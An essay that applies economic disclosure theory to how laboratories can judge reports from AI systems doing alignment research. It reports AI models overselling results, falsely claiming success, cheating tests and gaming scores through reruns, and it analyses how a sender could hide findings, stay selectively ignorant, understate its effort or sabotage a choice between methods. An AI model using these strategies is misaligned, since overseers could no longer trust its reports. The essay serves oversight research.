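# Verifiable disclosure and checkable claims in alignment research

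## Advisers who know more than the people they advise

In economics, verifiable disclosure is communication in which an informed party, the sender, can back its statements with evidence that a less informed party, the receiver, can check. After hearing the report, the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. Economists developed the theory around 1980, mostly to study markets, where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. It is now relevant to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend and to find out whether they do. AI systems have begun to carry out some of that research, and the humans who read their reports have usually seen much less of the work than the systems have.

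Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes two cases. A firm selling shares shows investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A furnace salesman shows a homeowner a chart in which one model costs less over its lifetime. Everything in both presentations may be true, but the investors and the homeowner still have reason to wonder what the firm and the salesman left out.

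### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Suppose first that the sender can only talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this case, which economists call cheap talk because the sender can make any statement without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. The paper shows that when the sender and receiver want different things, the sender reports only roughly, in effect naming one of several ranges in which the truth lies.

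*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the leading example. The state of the world is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, while the sender wants a slightly higher action, t + b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. If b is 1/20, the most informative report possible in equilibrium has only three versions: t is below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15. The receiver responds to each by choosing the middle of the range. A finer report would not be credible, because the sender would shade it upward and the receiver would expect this.

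Talk conveys even less information when the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is. A salesman who wants to sell both good and bad furnaces will call them all "excellent", so the buyer learns nothing from the word. Sobel gives talk about quality as an example of talk that cannot inform for this reason.

Hard evidence exists only if what it shows is true, so a sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Let M(t) be the set of messages the sender can send in state t. Under cheap talk, M(t) is the same in every state. At the other extreme, M(t) contains only the message "the state is t", so the sender has to tell the whole truth. Most work on disclosure studies cases between these extremes. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) follows the usual convention, in which a message is a set of states and the sender may send any set that contains the true one.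 If the true state is 7, the sender can say "at least 5" or "between 0 and 10", but not "at least 8".

A message m proves a claim if m is available only in states where the claim holds. With C for the set of states in which the claim is true, the condition is

{t : m ∈ M(t)} ⊆ C.

A claim is checkable in state t if some message in M(t), the set of messages available in that state, proves it. This definition depends heavily on the receiver knowing which messages are available in which states. For example, a signed certificate proves something only to a reader who knows that nobody could have forged it.

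*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) gives a small example. A government must allow a development project, shrink it or scrap it, depending on whether the threat to the environment is low, medium or high. The threat is in fact medium. The development firm wants the government to believe the threat is low. Only the firm holds evidence that rules this out, and it has no wish to produce it. An environmental organization wants the government to believe the threat is high, and neither party has evidence to refute that.

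### Three questions about checking

Someone who asks whether a claim can be checked may be asking whether the receiver would catch a false report, whether the receiver would notice an omission, or what resources the check requires.

The definition of proof deals only with false reports. In the government's case, the firm cannot produce evidence that the threat is low, because none exists. Whether the government notices a missing study depends on whether it knows the firm has one. Receivers often do not know the sender's evidence endowment, which is the evidence the sender actually holds. M(t) also leaves out the time and effort needed to present evidence. Banerjee and colleagues start by assuming that each party can present all its evidence at once, which they describe as an idealization without time limits. Readers' time is limited too, so they may not read a three-thousand-page filing even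 if it is true and complete.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game between two language models. The sender holds private facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message that may assert some of them and omit others. The receiver has a limited budget for tools that check some of the facts, and must then estimate all of them. Mahmud and colleagues scored fabrication (false statements about checkable facts), exaggeration (false statements about uncheckable facts) and omission separately. In tournaments among five models, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders also shifted among fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the facts became easier or harder to check, so a laboratory that makes fabrication hopeless should expect more exaggeration or omission.

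### Why an AI researcher may lean toward good news

The argument for giving alignment research to AI systems is mainly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI labor greatly accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. Carlsmith's goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This falls short of what Carlsmith calls hand-off, when humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the work. Until then, people still have to read the reports and decide what to do about them.

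*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each AI system helps humans study the next, somewhat more capable one. The system acts as an automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment research. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, a judgment based on many pieces of research of how likely the new system is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new system, and it helps study its own successor. An early mistake can therefore affect the assessments of many later systems.

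The interests of sender and receiver can differ here even if the AI system has no intention of deceiving anyone. Developers train language models partly on human judgments, making the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. When people misjudge answers, this training can favor false ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and the well-being of their users, attributes flattery to this kind of training, since a model that earns good marks for affirming people learns to agree with them. Bowkis and colleagues apply the point to research. Reviewers give good marks to work whose mistakes they overlook, so training removes only the mistakes they notice. This can happen without scheming, their term for an agent's covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective.

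Some evidence suggests that AI systems' reports already lean this way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one practitioner's experience of systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own measurements on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, and newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary research reports today. The direction of the errors matters more, because a false report of success favors the sender.

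It is therefore reasonable to treat an AI researcher as a sender that prefers a favorable verdict whatever the truth. This simplifying assumption may be unfair to some systems, but it is the cautious one. If it holds, Sobel's point about quality applies, and the system's bare assurance that a method works is no evidence that it does, so the verdict has to rest on what the system can show.

### Proofs, experiments and arguments

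Alignment research produces proofs, reproducible experiments and conceptual arguments. A proof derives a mathematical statement from stated assumptions, and a computer program can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A reproducible experiment comes with enough code, data and settings for someone else to rerun it and compare the results. A conceptual argument gives reasons for a conclusion that no calculation or currently possible experiment can settle, such as that a system that is honest in tests will stay honest once it has real power. Judging such an argument is a fuzzy task, which means it has no clear criteria of success and competent people may disagree.

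Carlsmith groups mathematics with ordinary empirical science because people have strong methods for judging both. For disclosure, it helps to separate them because they go wrong in different ways. A flawless proof may concern the wrong statement, while an accurately reported experiment may be the best of a hundred, with the other ninety-nine unreported. Most reports mix mathematical, empirical and conceptual work, and the conceptual part can be easy to overlook because it is often a single sentence interpreting the numbers.

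### A training method against deception

Suppose a laboratory wants one of its language models to be less deceptive and assigns an AI researcher to the problem. The AI researcher reports on a training method, and the laboratory decides whether to rely on the method, for example by using it on a model it plans to release. The AI researcher is the sender, the laboratory is the receiver, and the state t is how well the method really works. In this example, there are three possibilities: the method makes the model less deceptive in general, it helps only on tests like those the AI researcher worked with, or it does nothing.

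An AI researcher's method may work generally, work only narrowly, or do nothing. If chance played no part, a certified score sheet showing improvement on the familiar tests would rule out only the last case, so it would prove that the method does something but not that it works in general. The claim "this method works in general" proves nothing, because the researcher can write it in all three cases. A good score on a held-out test, one on data or settings that the researcher could neither see nor optimize against, comes closer to proving that it does, provided that the test is different enough for a narrow method to fail it. But a useless method sometimes scores well by luck, so the score sheet proves only that the model got this score on this occasion, which shifts the odds without excluding any of the three cases.

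Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran something close to this in 2026. Their AI researchers, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to correct ten faults in small open models. One fault was deception, which they defined as stating under pressure something that the model privately knows to be false. For that fault the AI researchers worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and tried to raise its scores on three parts of MASK, a standard set of test questions. A different set, DeceptionBench, was the held-out test. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

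(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using a geometric mean, so a method with no gain on one test scored zero overall. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

A false score would be hard to pass off, because a separate evaluator did the scoring and the AI researchers never saw the test examples. They also had to describe each method before any result came in, and could not revise the description afterward. Retraining one method as a check takes about half an hour on one high-end chip, so retraining all 1,601 would take around 800 chip-hours. Chen and colleagues say that there were far more methods than a person could inspect in this way.

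Omission is the hardest to judge from the best result alone. When Chen and colleagues compare AI methods with human researchers' ideas, the score they give for the best AI method is the highest of roughly 150, and they point out that this biases it upward. Readers can allow for the bias because the paper discloses the number of methods scored. A monitoring system also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same model so that noise might raise the score. The scores from such reruns are all genuine, but a laboratory that saw only the highest would be misled.

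How much the AI researcher discloses can also depend on the kind of decision the laboratory makes. Titova and Zhang observe that when the receiver can only say yes or no, a sender with an excellent product may stay vague, since showing that it is good enough gets the same yes. If the laboratory instead chooses, in fine steps, how much to rely on the method, a better method earns more reliance, so the AI researcher has a reason to show exactly how good it is.

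### Whether skepticism is enough

On one view, skepticism and checkable claims are enough to draw out what the AI researcher knows. If the laboratory assumes the least favorable state consistent with what it has been shown, an AI researcher with good news loses by withholding it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both writing in 1981, with the result that all the evidence comes out if the sender can prove any true claim. The laboratory would then need to know only the direction of the AI researcher's bias, and would not have to trust it at all. The opposing view is that true evidence can still mislead a careful reader. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists known reasons why the result fails, including evidence that cannot fully separate the true state from others, a receiver who is unsure what the sender can disclose, and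 disclosure costs. Supporters of the first view can accept that list and answer that laboratories control how the research is done, so they can log every run, hide the tests and pay for the checks. The doubters reply that logs and hidden tests make the scores reliable, but a safety decision also needs a judgment of what the scores mean. Bowkis and colleagues add that correct results can still combine into an overconfident assessment, because ten papers that share one doubtful assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

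## How skepticism can force full disclosure

The argument for relying on skepticism began with a question about consumer law. Laws against fraud forbid sellers to lie, but a seller can keep quiet about a defect without lying, so some people want laws that compel sellers to disclose particular facts. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that such laws add nothing if buyers can check any claim for free and think about the seller's motives, because the seller then discloses everything anyway.

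Grossman's example is a box that might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print any true statement on the label. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty. The buyer can work this out without any experience of the seller. Grossman assumes that the two have never dealt with each other and never will again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead.

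Grossman describes the result as a generalization of one in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980). In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version for a salesman with several pieces of data. *Covert learning and disclosure* traces the idea to a 1978 paper by the economist Kip Viscusi.

### A method of unknown quality

In the earlier example, an AI researcher has found a training method against deception. The method's quality is 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 means it does nothing and 3 means it works in general. The laboratory considers the four values equally likely. The AI researcher knows the true value and can either prove it, which takes no effort, or stay silent. The laboratory relies on the method in proportion to its estimate of the quality, and the AI researcher wants the laboratory to rely on it as much as possible.

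If the AI researcher stayed silent whatever the method's quality, the laboratory would estimate the quality at the average, 1.5. An AI researcher with a method of quality 2 or 3 would do better by proving it. Once it discloses in those two cases, silence can only mean 0 or 1, and the estimate falls to 0.5. It then does better by proving quality 1 as well, so silence can only mean 0. With a worthless method, the AI researcher does equally well by proving the quality or staying silent, and the laboratory learns the truth either way.

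This process is called unraveling. The rounds are steps in the laboratory's reasoning and don't need to actually happen, so a laboratory that has worked through them once will read silence as 0 from the start. The initial odds affect only the number of steps. If the laboratory thought quality 0 was 97 percent likely and the others 1 percent each, silence would be worth 0.06, and qualities 1, 2 and 3 would all be disclosed in the first round. If it thought quality 3 was 97 percent likely and the others 1 percent each, silence would be worth 2.94 and only quality 3 would be disclosed in the first round, but silence would still end up being worth 0.

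### The proof

Economists call each possible version of the sender a type, so the example has four types. In an equilibrium, every type does as well as it can given how the receiver responds, and the receiver's estimates fit what the types do. Let t be the quality and a(x) the receiver's action when its estimate is x. The action rises strictly with the estimate, and every type prefers a higher action.

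Suppose that in some equilibrium two or more types send the same message m, which may be silence or a vague statement. Let h be the best of these types. The receiver's estimate after m is an average over the types that send it, and some of them are worse than h, so

E[t | m] < h, and therefore a(E[t | m]) < a(h).

But type h could do better by proving that its quality is h and obtaining a(h), which contradicts the assumption that it was already doing as well as it could. So no two types can send the same message, and the receiver always learns the quality.

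Milgrom's proof is even shorter. The salesman holds data x about a product of quality θ and may report any set of possibilities that contains x. Write r(x) for the report. The salesman could always lay out x in full, so the report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

The buyer's estimate after hearing the salesman is never lower than the estimate the full data would support. Averaged over all possible data, both estimates equal the buyer's estimate before hearing anything. If the first were ever higher than the second, its average would be higher too, so the two are always equal.

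In this version, the buyer learns the salesman's data, which may be a poor guide to quality. Similarly, unraveling would give the laboratory everything the AI researcher knows about the method, but that may be only a score the method got by luck.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang's *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) separates the result into two parts. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because the receiver assumes the worst about anyone who conceals something. It is the only equilibrium because in every group of types that share a message, at least one type strictly gains by revealing itself. The second part can fail while the first holds. For example, if a shopper proves how much a product is worth to her, a monopolist can charge exactly that much, so she gains nothing from the proof. Ali and colleagues find that such games have many equilibria, ranging from no disclosure to full disclosure. Mathis's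 *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* gives conditions for both parts when senders can prove only some of what they know.

### What the proof assumes

The proof starts from the best type in the silent group, and the receiver can identify that type only if it knows which direction the sender prefers. A laboratory that gets the direction wrong will adjust its estimate the wrong way when a result is missing. An AI researcher promoting its own method presumably wants a high estimate. An AI system reporting on its own dangerous abilities might want a low one, in which case a missing result should raise the laboratory's estimate.

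Type h must also be able to prove that its quality is at least h. It does not have to prove its exact quality, because no worse type can send that message and so the receiver's estimate cannot fall below h. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) extends the analysis to several parties who can make certifiable statements before playing a game with one another, and gives conditions under which they reveal everything. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) restates the evidence requirement for the case where every type wants to pass for a better one. Each type must be able to prove that it belongs to some group in which it is the worst member.

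The proof compares a(h) with the action after silence and subtracts nothing for the effort of disclosure. At quality 1, the AI researcher gains only half a point in the second round, so it would stay silent if the effort outweighed that half point. Grossman limits the result to facts that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain the contribution. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient could not check that. The conceptual parts of alignment research look more like the doctor's knowledge than the diamond's weight.

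When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty on something easy to observe later. A lawyer who cannot explain a whole career to a client can offer to charge $1,000 if the case is lost and $10,000 if it is won. Grossman shows that if buyers dislike risk and cannot affect the outcome, they will suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty, so sellers offer full warranties. An AI researcher has nothing comparable to stake, and a safety method might fail in ways that no refund could fix.

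The result also requires that every type in the silent group could have disclosed evidence separating it from the group. If some senders are silent because they have no evidence, the best type in the group may be unable to distinguish itself, and worse types can stay silent without being identified. Milgrom acknowledges that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". This is a strong assumption to make about an AI researcher that has run thousands of experiments.

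A better estimate leads to a better action only if the receiver responds to every improvement. Milgrom's buyer does, buying a little more whenever the estimate rises. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies receivers with only a few options. In its example, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the product with an expensive add-on only if its expected quality is at least 3/4. Suppose the seller profits only from the add-on. If every seller with quality above 1/2 reports only that its quality is above 1/2, their average quality is exactly 3/4 and the buyer takes the add-on. A seller with quality 0.9 could prove it but would gain nothing, because the sale and the profit would be the same.

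Finally, the receiver has to draw the inference from silence. If the laboratory kept its estimate at 1.5 after silence, AI researchers with methods of quality 0 and 1 would never disclose. Milgrom also describes an odd outcome in which the buyer has resolved to ignore every report, so the salesman has no reason to make an informative one. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, including one he did not expect.

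### The skeptical strategy

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition among interested parties will give a decision maker all the relevant information. They found that competition is generally not enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because such a decision maker can rely on skeptical inference, assuming the worst that the evidence allows.

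As a rule for the laboratory, this works as follows. Let T(m) be the set of types that could have sent the message m. After hearing m, the laboratory acts as though the true type were the worst member of that set, min T(m). The true type t is always in the set, because it did send the message, so

min T(m) ≤ t.

The laboratory therefore never overrates the method. If type t can also prove "at least t", it can send a message m with min T(m) = t, and a sender that wants a high estimate will do so. The laboratory then acts as it would if it knew the truth.

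This argument uses no probabilities, so two people who disagree about how promising the method was to begin with can follow the same rule. It also works when the laboratory has only a few options. In the add-on example, a buyer who treats "at least 1/2" as exactly 1/2 will refuse the add-on, and sellers above 3/4 then have to prove their quality. Shishkin and colleagues confirm that full disclosure is among the equilibria the buyer likes best. The rule can be hard to stick to, however, because if all the sellers above 1/2 really are sending the same message, the expected quality is 3/4 and the buyer would do no worse by accepting the add-on.

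The rule also protects the laboratory from overrating methods whatever the sender wants, as long as the laboratory knows which types of sender could have sent each message. If disclosure is costly or some senders have no evidence, the rule leads the laboratory to underrate good methods. Underrating may be the better mistake when deciding whether to release a model, but rejecting every useful safety method would not make the laboratory safe.

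Skepticism is harder to apply to statistical evidence, because luck can give even a useless method a good score. A laboratory that always assumed the worst quality consistent with the scores would never rely on any method. Milgrom's model suggests assuming the worst about the undisclosed evidence instead. If the laboratory knows that the AI researcher ran five tests but sees only three scores, all good, it should assume that the other two were as bad as possible and estimate the quality from all five. The estimate may still be wrong, but the AI researcher cannot raise it by hiding a bad score.

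To do this, the laboratory has to know that there were five tests. Milgrom and Roberts make the stronger requirement that the decision maker know which variables are relevant. A laboratory that has never considered how the method performs in long conversations will not notice that the report leaves them out.

### Whom to blame for a vague report

In all these examples the worst type is easy to find, because every type wants to pass for a better one. Hagenbach and colleagues deal with senders whose wishes are more complicated. Let v(t | s) be the payoff of type s when the receiver takes it for type t. They say that s wants to masquerade as t if

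v(t | s) > v(s | s),

that is, if s does better when the receiver takes it for t than when the receiver knows the truth.

A vague message shows only that the sender belongs to some group of types. The receiver can discourage vagueness by assuming that the message came from what Hagenbach and colleagues call a worst-case type, a member of the group that no other member wants to masquerade as. No sender in the group then gains from being vague. In the apple example, the worst-case type is the seller with the fewest apples that the label allows.

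Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if two conditions hold, provided that the receiver attributes each unexpected message to a single type. First, whenever a message can prove that the sender belongs to a group of types, that group must contain a worst-case type. Second, each type must be able to send a message proving that it belongs to a group in which it is a worst-case type.

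One of their examples shows how little a sender may need to prove. The sender can be one of three types. The first wants to masquerade as the second, and the second as the third, but the first does not want to be taken for the third. The third type can then reveal itself by proving only that it is not the second, because the first type could send the same message but does not want to. If the second type can send every message the third can, the third cannot separate itself, and full revelation fails.

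Every group has a worst-case type as long as the wishes to masquerade never form a circle. A saboteur creates such a circle. Suppose exactly one of two safety methods works, and the AI researcher wants the laboratory to choose the other one. When the first method works, the AI researcher wants the laboratory to believe that the second does, and vice versa. Whichever method the laboratory takes silence to support, the saboteur stays silent when the other one works. No interpretation of silence makes the AI researcher reveal the truth, even though it could prove it at no cost. Skepticism is a good defense against an AI researcher that oversells its work, but it can fail against one that wants the laboratory to make mistakes.

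### When the sender chooses what to learn

So far we have assumed that the sender already has its information. An AI researcher, however, chooses which experiments to run, often unobserved, and may be able to prove its findings only roughly. Matteo Escudé's *Covert learning and disclosure*, accepted by the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2026, shows that under certain conditions the receiver still learns everything the sender discovered, even though both facts seem to favor the sender.

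The paper's worked example is abstract, but it fits the laboratory. A method either works in general or does not, and the laboratory initially gives it a 25 percent chance of working. The AI researcher can investigate in secret without reducing its payoff. If its findings put the chance at 50 percent or more, it can obtain a certificate that proves only that the chance is at least 50 percent. Otherwise it can only stay silent. The laboratory does not rely on the method if its own estimate is below 40 percent, relies on it partly from 40 percent up to 80 percent, and relies on it fully at 80 percent or more. The AI researcher's payoffs are 0, 1 and 3 respectively.

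Suppose the laboratory expects an investigation that ends at either 0 or 80 percent, and so relies fully on any method with a certificate. The possible results must average to the initial 25 percent, so the good result comes up about 31 percent of the time. But the AI researcher could secretly run a weaker investigation that ends at 0 or 60 percent, which would earn the same certificate about 42 percent of the time. The laboratory should foresee this. The researcher has an incentive to weaken the investigation until the good result is exactly 50 percent, the lowest that qualifies. In equilibrium, the researcher investigates until it reaches 0 or 50 percent, and the laboratory correctly takes the certificate to mean 50 percent.

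The laboratory learns everything the AI researcher found, even though the certificate cannot distinguish 50 percent from 80. If AI researchers had simply been given their information, some at 50 percent and some at 80, both groups would have shown the same certificate and the laboratory could not have told them apart. The AI researcher's choice to find out so little is still a problem. A 2024 version of *Covert learning and disclosure* describes the sender's remaining influence as a choice to stay selectively ignorant.

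The theorem depends on these conditions:

- The state has only two values.
- The sender never loses when the receiver's belief rises, and where its payoff jumps at some belief, it gets the higher payoff at that belief.
- The sender can gather any kind of information free of charge, and the receiver sees neither the investigation nor its result.
- What the sender can say depends only on what it ends up believing, so it cannot prove which tests it ran.
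- For each message, there is a lowest belief at which the sender can send it, and the receiver knows which beliefs allow which messages.
- Some message, even when the receiver reads it as skeptically as possible, leaves the sender strictly better off than the receiver's initial belief would.

When all these conditions hold, every equilibrium reveals everything the sender discovered. If only the last condition fails, there is an equilibrium in which the sender learns and reveals nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender. In the example, this happens if the laboratory starts at 45 percent, because it already relies partly on the method and a certificate for 50 percent would not make it rely on the method more. A laboratory that already favors a method may therefore leave the sender with no reason to investigate it.

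The choice of certificate also affects how much the sender learns. If the laboratory adds a second certificate for findings of at least 90 percent, the AI researcher investigates until it reaches 0 or 90 percent, and its expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The receiver does best when only conclusive good news can be proved. The AI researcher then finds out for certain whether the method works and reports the result. Real investigations cost money and rarely end in certainty, so laboratories cannot copy this system directly. But it suggests that a demanding standard can produce better research as well as stricter screening, as long as a good method has a realistic chance of meeting it.

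A new certificate can also hurt the sender. In another example from the paper, the receiver starts at 50 percent and the sender can prove nothing. When the sender says it does not know, the receiver believes it, and the sender's payoff is 2. Once the sender can prove findings of at least 90 percent, its expected payoff falls to 5/3, because the receiver no longer believes the sender when it says it does not know. Likewise, an AI researcher that could easily have tested a method should get little credit for reporting that it has no results.

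## When silence can be innocent

An AI researcher that reports no results sometimes has none. Its runs may have crashed, or its scores may have been too noisy to support any conclusion, and it usually cannot prove that it isn't hiding something. This is the simplest starting point for people who doubt that skepticism is enough. The problem arises even when the researcher has at most one finding to report and so cannot pick the best of many.

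Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news. In equilibrium, managers then disclose only part of what they know.

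### Hiding among senders with nothing to show

Suppose a training method's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the AI researcher has a finding that proves the quality, and it can show or withhold that finding. Otherwise it knows no more than the laboratory and can only stay silent. As before, it wants the laboratory's estimate of the quality to be as high as possible.

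If every researcher with a finding disclosed it, only those with nothing to show would be silent, and the laboratory would estimate their methods at the average, 0.5. A researcher with a finding of 0.2 would then do better by staying silent too, so full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium. Instead, researchers disclose findings above some threshold T and hide the rest. A researcher exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so T must equal the laboratory's estimate after silence. That estimate averages the researchers with no finding, whose methods have an average quality of 1/2, and those hiding one, whose methods average T/2:

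T = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pT(T/2)] / [(1 − p) + pT].

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(1 − p)(1/2 − T) = pT²/2.

With s for the square root of 1 − p, the only solution between 0 and 1 is

T = s / (1 + s).

| Chance that the sender holds a finding (p) | Threshold, and estimate after silence | Loss to a sender with no finding | Share of silent senders hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 29% |
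| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 90% |

The left side of the rearranged equation is the total loss of the senders with no finding, whose methods average 1/2 but receive an estimate of T. The right side is the total gain of the senders who hide bad findings, whose methods average T/2 and also receive an estimate of T. The two sides are equal because the laboratory's estimates are right on average. The gain from hiding therefore comes entirely from honest senders with nothing to show, and each of them loses more as p rises because they make up a smaller share of the silent group.

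Hiding also declines slowly as more researchers have findings. When 99 percent of researchers have a finding, 9 percent of findings are still hidden. To reduce that to 1 percent, about 99.99 percent of researchers would need to have one.

Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the threshold is also unique for other distributions and always lies below the average quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the chance of disclosure depends only on p. Researchers known to work on better methods would then report no more often, because the laboratory would expect more of them and rate their silence more highly.

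This equilibrium already involves skepticism about silence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that the equilibrium threshold produces the lowest estimate after silence of any threshold the sender might use. Raising the threshold makes it more likely that a silent sender is hiding something, which lowers the estimate, but it also adds better findings to the hidden ones, which raises it. Above the equilibrium threshold, the second effect is larger.

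The laboratory could go further and rate every silent researcher at 0, as the skeptical strategy requires. Researchers would then disclose every finding above 0. But nearly all of those who remained silent would be honest, with methods averaging 0.5, so the laboratory would have to keep using an estimate it knew was wrong.

Penalties for silence have a similar drawback. In this example, the penalty would have to reach 0.5 before researchers disclosed every finding, because by then the laboratory would rate silence at 0.5. If the laboratory could not tell who was hiding something, it would at that point be penalizing only researchers with nothing to show. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) finds that large enough litigation charges can increase voluntary disclosure, but that some of the cost falls on firms that received no information and cannot prove that they received none. Penalizing proven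 concealment is much better. Kartik and colleagues cite a $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015, after it failed to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

In the earlier example, where quality is 0, 1, 2 or 3, suppose the AI researcher may have no proof to show. It then always hides a quality of 0, and hides a quality of 1 if it has proof less than two thirds of the time.

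### Why better-equipped senders face more skepticism

The estimate after silence falls as p rises. *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games* (Rappoport, 2018) extends this result to senders who may hold many kinds of evidence. The extended result depends on which types of sender can mimic which others. For example, a suspect with an alibi can conceal it and look like a suspect without one, but not the other way around.

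Let g(t) be the probability that the receiver first gives to type t, and f(t) the probability after some change in its beliefs. Under f, the receiver expects the sender to have more evidence if

f(t)/g(t) ≥ f(t′)/g(t′) whenever type t can mimic type t′.

In other words, types that can mimic others have become relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that such a change never makes any receiver respond more favorably to any message, and that any other change makes some receiver respond more favorably to some message. Both results concern the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

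In Rappoport's example, an entrepreneur tests new software and reports to an investor, who provides funding equal to the product's expected value. If the test produces good reviews, the product is worth 5. If the test fails and produces no usable evidence, the product is worth 3 on average. If the test shows that ordinary users cannot use the software, the product is worth 0, or 1 if the engineers have added a tutorial. An entrepreneur with either bad result can claim that the test failed. When all four outcomes are equally likely, this claim brings funding of (3 + 0 + 1)/3 = 4/3.

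Now the investor learns that the test and the engineers are better than it thought. It puts the chance of no evidence at 1/12, of inaccessible software at 1/6, of a tutorial at 1/4 and of good reviews at 1/2. Funding for a supposedly failed test falls to 1. (Rappoport gives 6/5, but these probabilities work out to 1.) The fall is not obvious in advance, because a tutorial is now more likely relative to having no fix, and that change alone would raise the estimate.

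Senders therefore benefit from seeming to have little evidence. Rappoport cites research finding that jurors who know more about forensics expect more hard evidence from prosecutors and are less willing to convict without it, which gives prosecutors a reason to avoid them. By the same reasoning, a fast AI researcher with plenty of computing power deserves less benefit of the doubt when it reports nothing, so it has a reason to understate how much work it did.

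The same incentive can make progress reports less useful. If an early result suggests that the sender will have more evidence later, disclosing it makes the receiver more skeptical at the end. Rappoport shows that early inspections never help, whatever the receiver's preferences and initial beliefs, if any two types of sender that cannot mimic each other early on still cannot do so later, however they develop. Otherwise, an early inspection can help by distinguishing senders before their evidence lets one pass for the other.

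Rappoport also considers a receiver who does not know which way the sender is biased. The sender then wants the receiver to believe it has the opposite bias. For example, an AI researcher promoting its own method would want to seem like a harsh critic of the method, because the laboratory would then suspect the researcher of hiding good results.

### When disclosure is costly

A sender may also hold evidence and decide it is not worth showing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper on firms, studied senders who lose something by disclosing, which may be because producing and verifying the evidence takes work or because letting others see it does them harm. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a drinks company whose list of ingredients might reveal a secret recipe to its competitors.

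Suppose every AI researcher has a finding and pays a fixed cost c to disclose it. Those below a threshold T stay silent, so the laboratory estimates silence at T/2. At the threshold, the net benefit of disclosure must equal that estimate:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If the cost is 0.1, researchers don't disclose findings below 0.2. The laboratory then knows that every silent researcher has a finding below 0.2, but it can't tell a finding of 0.19 from one of 0.01. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

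Smith notes that disclosure does not raise the average price investors pay, because one firm's gain is another's loss. A firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, and so save the cost of disclosure. Jovanovic similarly finds that markets as a whole produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that governments should subsidize sales made without it. Jovanovic warns that this may depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. A laboratory deciding whether to release an AI model has more reason than most buyers to want the evidence, and it can pay for the checks itself.

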